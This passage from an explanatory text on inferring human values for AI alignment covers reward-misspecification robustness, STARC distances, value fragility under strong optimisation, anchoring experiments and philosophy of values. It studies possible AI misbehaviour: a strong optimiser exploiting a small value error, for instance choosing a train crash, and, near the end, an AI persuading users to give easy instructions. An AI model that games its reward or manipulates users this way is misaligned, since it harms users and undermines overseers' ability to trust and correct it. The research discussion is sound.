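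| Does the formula fit the comparisons? | The probability depends only on a difference in reward | Have raters compare A with B, B with C and A with C many times, and see whether the log-odds add up |
| Are raters equally reliable? | β is missing from the formula | Give several raters the same pairs, and compare how consistent they are by person and by topic |
| Do errors have a direction? | No term for length, tone or flattery | Change only that feature of a response, and see whether raters' choices shift |
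| Do raters want the same things? | r has no label for the rater | Fit r separately for each group and each set of instructions, and compare the rankings |
| Did raters see what happened? | r applies to the actual behaviour | Have a second group judge the same behaviour with full logs and more time |
| Did raters consider what comes next? | The discount factor | Have people judge a reply alone, then again after reading the rest of the conversation |
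| Do ratings match what people want in use? | The same r explains the ratings and guides the training | Compare people's ratings with their own later choices and with how satisfied they are |
| Which pairs did raters see? | The fit weights each opponent by how often it appears | Refit with different weights on the pairs, and see whether the top response changes |

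## How much a slightly wrong decision model changes the inferred values

No decision model describes people exactly, so an analyst needs to know whether a nearly right model gives nearly right values. Hadamard's third condition, stability, concerns small errors in the data, but small errors in the model of the forward process can distort the result as much. In the camera with two similar sensors, suppose the second sensor mixes 52% of the left point with 48% of the right, while the engineer believes it mixes 51% with 49%. A scene of 3 and 7 gives readings of 5 and 4.92, from which the engineer reconstructs a scene of 1 and 9.

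### A precise wrong answer or a vague right one

The guest with a temptation of 1.5 towards cake actually values cake 0.5 less than fruit. An analyst who assumes β = 1 and no temptation will infer that the guest values cake 1 more than fruit, and observing more choices will make the analyst more confident in this wrong number.

A second analyst allows for a temptation of up to 2 in either direction. The difference in value can then be anything from −1 to 3. This range contains the true difference, but the host cannot tell from it what to serve. With a limit of 1, the range is 0 to 2, which does not contain the true difference.

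A narrow decision model lets the data identify the values, but it is false. Making it richer brings it closer to the truth, but the data then identify less. A narrow model is still a reasonable choice if its errors change the inferred values only slightly, so the analyst has to find out which errors have little effect.

### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

Measuring the harm requires a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance takes the difference in each reward, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. It can be large between two functions that agree about everything that matters and tiny between two that are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate therefore use a family of distances called STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison. The version they use most works in three steps:

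1. Remove everything that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can change, since these never affect how policies rank in the given environment. For a single choice between snacks, this means subtracting the average reward, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1.
2. Divide by the length of the result, here √2, so that the units don't matter.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two standardised functions.

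The answer always lies between 0 and 1.

| True rewards (cake, fruit, bread) | Inferred rewards | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate prove that the STARC distance limits how much a person can lose when an AI relies on an inferred reward function. If the AI swaps one policy for another that the inferred function ranks at least as high, the person loses at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the highest and lowest total reward they could get. For some such swap, the loss is also at least a smaller positive constant times the same product, so a large distance always means that some swap would cause a large loss relative to that gap. Any other distance with both properties agrees with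 STARC up to constant factors.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Let f be the decision model the analyst assumes and g the way people really decide. The analyst observes the policy g(R) and finds some reward function that would produce the same policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
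- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f would determine the reward function up to equivalence if it were true;
- f and g are different.

Two reward functions can be called "equivalent" if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way. In a graded version of the definition, the distance between them must be at most some small number ε. The third condition excludes cases in which the errors of f and g cancel.

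This definition implies that a model is robust to an error exactly when people behave as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. For example, a person with β = 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling rewards doesn't change how policies rank, so an analyst who gets β wrong still gets the ranking right.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
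|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus for randomness |

Under the optimality model, each possible record of behaviour corresponds to exactly one set of best policies, so any departure from the model that changes the record leads the analyst to the wrong set. The Boltzmann model tolerates some departures because the record also reveals the scale of the rewards, which isn't needed to rank policies. An error that changes only the inferred scale therefore leaves the ranking correct.

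An AI that only needs the best policy can still use the Boltzmann model when some of its assumptions are wrong. For example, raters may be careful with jokes and hurried with medical answers, but the AI can still learn the best policy because they pick the better response most often in both cases. The full ranking is more easily wrong, because inferring it requires one β for all situations. Someone who prefers cake to fruit and fruit to bread might take cake 60% of the time and, out of habit, bread 25% and fruit 15%. The analyst would correctly infer that cake is best but would rank bread above fruit, so an AI that runs out of cake would serve bread.

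The tempted guest falls outside even the forgiving condition, because the guest takes the worse snack most often. Someone who values variety can fall outside it too. Suppose a person who maximises causal entropy must book a snack for tomorrow, choosing either a set snack worth 0.5 or a menu of two snacks worth 0 each. As before, this person values the menu at 0.69, and so books it slightly more often than the set snack. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the menu is the better booking.

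### A wrong discount factor or environment

Under all three models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate derive this from their earlier result about new environments. If two reward functions at distance 1 produce the same record, any inferred reward function must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

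In the two towns, suppose the person who tosses a coin each morning has a discount factor of 0.9, but the analyst believes it is 0.89. One reward function that fits the coin tosses makes being in A worth 1,000 more than being in B. For the person to be indifferent, leaving A must then bring 890 more at once than staying, to offset a future loss of 0.89 × 1,000. With the true discount factor that loss is 900, so the same function describes someone who gains 10 each morning by ending up in A rather than B. Swapping the towns gives a function that fits the coin tosses equally well but describes someone who gains 10 each morning by ending up in B.

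The spurious gain is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the difference in value between the towns, and the theorem puts no limit on that difference. If the analyst can rule out differences above 10, the spurious gain is at most 0.1 a morning. Limits on the size of rewards helped in the same way when the risk on the driver's road changed from 20% to 21%. The theorem is therefore more a reason to set such limits when fitting rewards than a prediction of what happens once they are set. But an error of 0.1 in a conventional discount factor is easy to make. Even with differences limited to 10, that error allows a spurious gain of 1 a morning, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into a clear preference.

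### Small errors in the record

An analyst never observes the exact policy, and a slightly wrong decision model often has the same effect as a slightly wrong record of behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that a small change in the policy is guaranteed to cause only a small change in the inferred reward function exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. Continuous decision models, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, never meet this condition.

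The problem arises when people are nearly indifferent. Someone who takes cake 50.1% of the time and someone who takes it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, so their STARC distance is 1, yet it takes about a million choices to tell 50.1% from a coin toss. With β = 1, the difference in value is only 0.004, so either person loses very little by getting the wrong snack. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns only reward functions close to zero, and suggest requiring a minimum size. If the analyst knows that the difference is at least 1, one person takes cake at least 73% of the time and the other at most 27%, which is easy to tell apart.

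Instability is more serious when the data come from two environments that are too similar. The conditions in Cao and colleagues' result about two environments form a system of linear equations, and its singular values measure how strongly the data respond to different combinations of the unknowns. The smallest singular value is always zero, because adding a constant to all the unknown values changes nothing. Cao and colleagues remark that the stability of their result depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. When this ratio is large, small errors in the data become large errors in the rewards.

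With the road between the two towns closed, this ratio is about 20, and an error of 0.01 in the log-odds of setting out from A changes the inferred difference in value between the towns by 0.011. Suppose instead that the road stays open but fails one time in a hundred, sending the traveller back. The two environments still pass the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, so unlimited data would determine the rewards. But the ratio is now about 4,000, and the difference in value is about 1,100 times the log-odds. The same error of 0.01 changes the inferred difference by 11, which is more than the whole difference between the flat and lopsided rewards. Estimating the difference in value to within 1 would take about 19 million mornings of data.

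A wrong decision model does the same harm here as sampling error, but collecting data on more mornings does not reduce it. If travellers are slightly more reluctant to set out when they have heard that the road sometimes fails, and the model omits this, the analyst will infer a large difference in value between the towns. The analyst can calculate the ratio of the error in the inferred values to the error in the model before collecting any data, as with the rank test, and should prefer environments that differ a lot from each other.

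### Experiments with wrong models of people

The theorems concern the worst case, while experiments give some idea of what is typical. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies assumptions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the decision model. The paper tests this analysis on control tasks with discrete and continuous actions, using both simulated and human data. Under these assumptions, improving the model of people reliably improves the inferred values, so better models are worth developing.

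Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions made by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between reward functions, which can be small even when the two are opposites. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, but (1, 0) and (6, 5) fit the cake record equally well. Many of their results further require strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the fit must worsen at some minimum rate as the reward function moves away from the best one. Fixing the reward for fruit at 0 gives the cake record a single best fit, but the rate still depends on the person's choices. An error of 0.1 percentage points changes the inferred difference in value by 0.005 if the person takes cake 73% of the time, and by about 0.7 if they take it 99.9% of the time. Hong and colleagues do not settle whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

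Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. Inferring these people's values by assuming Boltzmann rationality by default worked far worse than using the correct model of each bias. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the default. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

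A small example shows how this can happen, and also how a bias can help. Suppose an agent can collect either prize x, which is worth 10 and is five steps away, or prize y, which is worth 2 and is one step away. The agent's choices have no noise, and the analyst knows the value of x but not of y. A patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes for x, and would do the same if y were worth nothing. A short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes y.

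| What the analyst assumes about the agent that takes y | What the analyst infers about y |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5 (correct) | Worth at least 0.6 |
| Discount factor 0.6 (right type, wrong strength) | Worth at least 1.3 |
| Discount factor 0.9 (patient) | Worth at least 6.6 |

The first two conclusions are true and the third is false. The short-sighted agent's behaviour also shows that y is worth something, which the patient agent's behaviour never would.

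An analyst can also be wrong about the options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, sort these errors into classes and find that some do much more harm than others. At worst, the inference moves towards the opposite of the true reward function. Suppose the canteen has run out of cake, and a customer whose favourite is cake takes fruit 73% of the time and bread 27%. An analyst who thinks cake was available will conclude that this customer likes cake least.

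The reverse error, leaving out an option that was available, can be harmless. Suppose all three snacks are available and a Boltzmann-rational customer takes cake 67% of the time, fruit 24% and bread 9%. An analyst who doesn't know about the cake, and has records only of the days when the customer took something else, still sees fruit chosen over bread by 24 to 9, or about 2.7 to 1, and so infers the correct difference in value between them. An analyst who is unsure whether an option was available should therefore check how the inferred values change if it is treated as unavailable.

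### What small errors cost a strong optimiser

The harm from an error in the inferred values also depends on how hard an AI pursues them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that shifts probability towards the states of the world that it values most. In one version, the AI multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(k × value), where k measures its optimising power, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

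In their example, an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. It agrees with the humans about three of the four outcomes but is wrong about the fourth, a crash.

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If the outcomes start out equally likely, the average value to humans is 0.5 at k = 0. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to about 0.006 at k = 50. With the correct values, the average at k = 10 would be 0.87.

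Cross and colleagues call an AI's values catastrophic if the average value to humans falls to the lowest possible level as power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimising. Suppose developers can guarantee only that the AI agrees with humans on some share of a finite list of states. If humans consider no state perfect, a guarantee that allows even one disagreement also allows catastrophic values, because the AI may rate the worst state as perfect. If humans consider some states perfect and assign at least three different values, the AI's values can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about all the perfect states and at least one more. In a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass any test that tolerates a small error or a small probability of error. The proof adds a spike to the AI's values at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never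 samples it.

An AI can also serve people badly when it knows everything they care about but gets the trade-offs wrong. In another example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as the owners do, but weighs them differently. It may spend the whole budget on making as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. It will still reach an outcome where neither quantity can rise without the other falling, so the possible damage depends on how bad the worst such outcome is for the owners.

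These results prove that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues say estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces. They consider a preference for simple functions, but the probabilities then depend on the choice of programming language, as they did for Armstrong and Mindermann. The spike is also an unnatural error. A systematic error in the decision model is more worrying because it affects many responses at once. If flattery sways raters, the highest-scoring replies will tend to be the most flattering, and a stronger optimiser will find more of them.

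The STARC distance between the two sets of railway values is 0.75, which reveals an error that agreement on three outcomes out of four would hide. But the constant in its guarantee can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes with human values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the AI's only error is to rate the worst one at 1. The distance is then about 0.06, yet a perfect optimiser would choose the worst outcome. A small average error is reassuring only if the AI doesn't optimise too hard. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which pick from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

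### Running a sensitivity check

An analyst can measure how much the choice of decision model matters for a particular question by fitting several models and comparing the answers. The analyst first writes down the question, since the same models may give similar answers to one question and different answers to another. The analyst then lists decision models that an informed critic might defend, for instance by changing one assumption at a time from the checklist for auditing a method, and fits each one to the same data. After dropping any model that fits clearly worse than the others, the analyst answers the question with each remaining model and reports all the answers with the list of models.

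The student stays in school with probability 73% when the future after staying is worth 2 more than the future after leaving. A government wants to know what a grant worth 0.5 to students who stay would do, what would happen if the two futures became equally good, and whether staying is currently better for the student. All four models in the table fit the record perfectly.

| Decision model | Worth of school itself, compared with leaving | Stays with the grant | Stays if the futures become equal | Advantage of staying to the student |
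|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | −0.8 | 82% | 31% | 1 |
| γ = 0.95 | −0.9 | 82% | 29% | 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0 | 82% | 50% | 1 |
| γ = 0.9, and pressure from parents adds 1.5 to staying | −2.3 | 82% | 31% | −0.5 |

The government can rely on the 82% figure. For the second question, it should report a range of 29% to 50% and try to learn how far ahead students look. The third answer changes sign if parents apply pressure, so further analysis of this record won't settle it. Someone would have to find out whether parents do apply pressure, and decide whether pleasing them is part of what the student values.

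When many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well under one model, the analyst should report the highest and lowest answers they give. An algorithm that returns a single function hides the rest of that range, and so does averaging the answers across models.

The analyst can extend the check by simulating people with known rewards who decide by one of the models on the list, fitting a different model to their choices, and measuring the error, much as Chan and colleagues did. If an AI will optimise the fitted reward function hard, the analyst should also give people more time and information than the original raters had to examine the options that the function ranks highest, because average agreement over ordinary options is weak evidence about those options.

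The spread covers only the listed models. All four rows in the table assume that the future after staying is worth 2 more than the future after leaving, but that difference depends on the value given to the reference option. Setting that value 3 higher for students who leave, with γ = 0.9, raised the inferred worth of school itself to 1.9. On that assumption, 87% would stay if the two futures became equally good, which is far outside the reported range.

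## Whether people have definite values for a method to recover

Analysts who infer a person's values usually assume that the values existed before anyone watched the person choose or asked them a question, just as a sharp scene existed before someone took a blurred photograph of it. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this assumption is true, and what an analyst should try to recover depends on the answer.

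### Definite values and imperfect choices

Most of the methods described so far treat a person as having a reward function and sometimes failing to act on it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* defends a similar view, in which values are psychological facts. How much someone values an outcome is how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. For example, we can be confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we know nothing else about the cousin, because a scorpion threatens their health, which nearly everyone values.

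The paper writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o in itself. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much the person believes o changes the expected value from x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her. An IRL program that observed her getting the injection might infer that vaccination itself is rewarding to her, and would then keep recommending the vaccine after flu had died out.

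An analyst who accepts this view still has an inverse problem, but the unknown now includes people's reasons for wanting things. But even when a person's values are definite, there can be more than one candidate to recover. Suppose someone smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking is nearly harmless. The value they place on smoking and the value they would place on it if they knew the risk are both facts about them. The paper leaves open which of the two an AI should serve.

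Evidence cited for definite values includes neuroscience studies that explain motivation as the brain computing expected value in a common currency. The case would be much stronger if researchers could measure that currency and use it to predict choices in unfamiliar situations, and weaker if the measurements changed with irrelevant details of how the experimenter posed the question.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

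Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls it optimistic to assume we can extract the real values a person is imperfectly pursuing. To isolate the difficulty, he imagines an analyst with unlimited computation and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

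With the table, an AI can imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it has to change some entries and keep others, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to decide which to change. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts everything, so they cannot use accuracy to choose between models of mistakes. For example, the table would show that a guest eats cake at dinner, orders fruit a day ahead and regrets the cake afterwards, but not which of these was the error. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports him by showing that any reward function fits the table under some decision model.

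He doubts that describing every human bias would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Evolution shaped our decision-making to favour reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably "reproductive success", which is not what people mean by their values. He suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

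Christiano still thinks the approach is promising, and it works in narrow domains. Drivers, for example, are rational enough that a simple model of their errors is adequate. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. His argument would be much weaker if someone found a rule for identifying mistakes whose results people accepted even in cases its inventor had not considered. Researchers could not confirm such a rule by observing behaviour alone, because they would also need to know whether people accepted its results.

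### Values that form when someone asks

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes experiments suggesting that people may not have definite values to find. In one, 55 business students saw six products and were asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. A random device decided which of the two answers would count for a real sale, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

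| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the better wine above the other. In all five groups, the average offer for the keyboard was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the average offer for the trackball. Someone could therefore rely on the answers to choose which of the two to give a student, but not to choose between giving a student the keyboard or $30.

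Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her social security number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, and she happens to say yes. She remembers this answer, so she later prices the average wine at $25 or more and the rare wine higher. Her later choices are consistent, and an economist could fit a reward function to them. More of her choices would narrow the estimate, but it would still depend partly on her social security number.

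The students might not have known what the products were worth. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound, then asked what they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. People first asked about a payment of 10 cents demanded 40 cents on average, while those first asked about 50 cents demanded 60. Both groups had heard the sound, so they knew what they were pricing. A third group, who saw no suggested payment, demanded 44 cents. On Ariely and colleagues' account, 44 cents need not be the true value either, because a person's first answer depends on whatever else happens to influence them at the time.

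Calling the effect of the social security number an error doesn't tell us what the student's price would have been without it, and she may never have had a definite price. An analyst who accepts that she had none should try to infer the range itself, here $5 to $30. That range would describe the student's own values, unlike the identified sets discussed earlier, which described the analyst's uncertainty about a definite value.

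The evidence for anchoring of prices is mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they failed to replicate the original results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Some later attempts have found the effect and others have not. In one large sample, a random price had no effect on what people would accept for a bottle of wine. Anchoring of factual estimates, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, has held up much better. People could be easily swayed about facts and still have firm values. Experiments with familiar goods and long series of real purchases would help settle this. If the effect fades in those experiments, many everyday values are probably definite enough to infer.

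### Values as the best interpretation of a person

Other philosophers hold that saying what someone values means giving an interpretation that makes sense of them. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker whose language nobody had translated. We might notice that she accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. But which sentences she accepts depends on both what they mean and what she believes, much as a driver's choices depend on both her beliefs and her desires. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards. He thought we had to do this, because if no interpretation made a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs at all.

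The record of behaviour could not rule out the reversed guest, but charity does, because it requires us to interpret people as generally acting for good reasons.

In 1974 David Lewis applied similar principles to an imagined man called Karl. Lewis supposed that we knew every physical fact about Karl, including the state of his brain, and had to work out what he believes, wants and means. On Lewis's principles, we should interpret Karl as having good reasons for what he does, and as believing and wanting what someone with his history ought to believe and want. Lewis was confident that these constraints lead to one answer in the end. He thought that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, this would show that we had not found all the constraints. Davidson accepted that some freedom would remain, but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius,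 which resembles the harmless ambiguity in a reward function's units and zero point.

Daniel Dennett thought the freedom could go further. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. For example, we can predict that a chess program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. According to Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. He allowed that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs the person really had.

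Tan and colleagues propose a modern form of charity, which interprets people as making good use of limited time and attention. For instance, a person may act out of habit because planning takes effort. They think this assumption may avoid the problem that defeats a preference for simple explanations. It also gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. The assumption would rule out the reversed guest, since nobody saves effort by carefully working out the best option and then taking the worst. It is less helpful with the guest who orders fruit a day ahead. The longer deliberation counts in favour of fruit, but the guest may have spent it thinking about how the order would look to others.

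On this view, the analyst can still treat inferring values as an inverse problem, as long as the assumptions explicitly include the principles of interpretation. The analyst should report only what all the good interpretations have in common. To find out how much that is, researchers could give several skilled interpreters the same detailed record of a person's life and have them work independently. If they agreed more as the record grew, Lewis's confidence would look justified, but if they continued to disagree, that would favour Dennett.

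### Objections to aiming at preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment even when people have them. A preference records only that one thing ranks above another. Two people may prefer the train to a plane, one because of the climate and the other out of fear of flying. They would react differently to a plane with no emissions, but we could not predict this from a list of their past choices. This agrees with the account of Miriam's vaccine, but Tan and colleagues add that people sometimes cannot weigh their values against each other at all. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

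A gap of this kind would affect the person's choices. Suppose that in repeated surveys they choose each country half the time, but when two offers differ only by a small raise in the secure country, they take the raise 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that they will also choose the secure country with the raise over the democratic one 95% of the time. If they still choose it only about half the time, no reward function fits their choices under that model. This would not prove that their values have gaps, because someone with a definite ranking could make the same choices if they found unlike options harder to compare than similar ones.

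Preferences also change. The smoker's preferences would change with better information, and an AI could aim at what the smoker would want if they knew the facts. This approach does not work for someone who takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or who adapts to an oppressive situation until it seems normal. Tan and colleagues point out that in such cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an AI cannot choose between them on that basis. They conclude that learning a reward function suits limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another.

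Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, classified 94 papers on value alignment to find out how common it is to aim at preferences. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences in their place, 87% relied on maximising utility and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. But the papers were chosen from those citing four influential works, most of which are about training on human feedback, so a high share of preference-based methods was to be expected. Some of the classifications are also unreliable, since two readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, compared with about 85% on whether it used preferences.

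The survey therefore documents a habit among researchers but cannot show that it is a mistake. Smart and colleagues base that criticism on anthropology, arguing that what a value means depends on the cultural situation in which people act on it. The criticism would be weaker if a reward function learned from people's choices in some settings also predicted what they would choose after careful thought in very different ones.

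### Changing the unknown

An analyst who doubts that people have a definite reward function can still apply the identification test to something more likely to exist.

| Unknown | Relevant data | What the analyst still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of a limited task, such as a safe arrival | How people perform the task | Where the task ends, and what mistakes look like within it |
| What people would judge on reflection | What they choose after more time, information and argument | Which kinds of reflection count |
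| The standards of a role, such as a good assistant | Judgements of whether behaviour meets the standards | Who sets the standards, and that the judges can recognise them |

Judgement on reflection may not be definite either. Suppose some guests hear the case for health first and settle on fruit, while others hear the case for pleasure first and settle on cake. Then there is no single reflective judgement to recover, because the conclusion depends on the order of the arguments. An experimenter can check for this by varying the order. If guests reach the same conclusion in either order, the analyst has a definite judgement to recover, even if the guests had no settled view beforehand.

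Sometimes the standards of an assistant's role settle what it should do without anyone knowing how a person ranks the options. According to Tan and colleagues, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard. It would explain to the would-be emigrant what each country offers and leave the decision to them, without claiming to know which is better. This is the right behaviour whichever way the person leans, so the analyst doesn't have to find out.

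Another option is to build an AI that keeps asking instead of seeking a final answer. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that when a preference is unclear, the AI should protect the person's agency, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. But if Ariely and colleagues are right, questions can create the preferences they are meant to reveal. An AI that first asks whether a student would pay $50 for a keyboard may set a precedent that her later answers follow, and it will then take their consistency as confirmation that she had the preference all along. Developers could test for this by wording the same question differently for different people, and have the AI rely only on conclusions that don't depend on the wording.

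An AI that keeps asking may also try to influence what people ask for. Tan and colleagues consider an AI whose reward depends on the user's current instructions and which adds up its rewards over time. Such an AI has a reason to persuade the user to give it instructions that are easy to satisfy. They suggest designing AI systems that pursue each instruction but have no preference among sequences of instructions, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.
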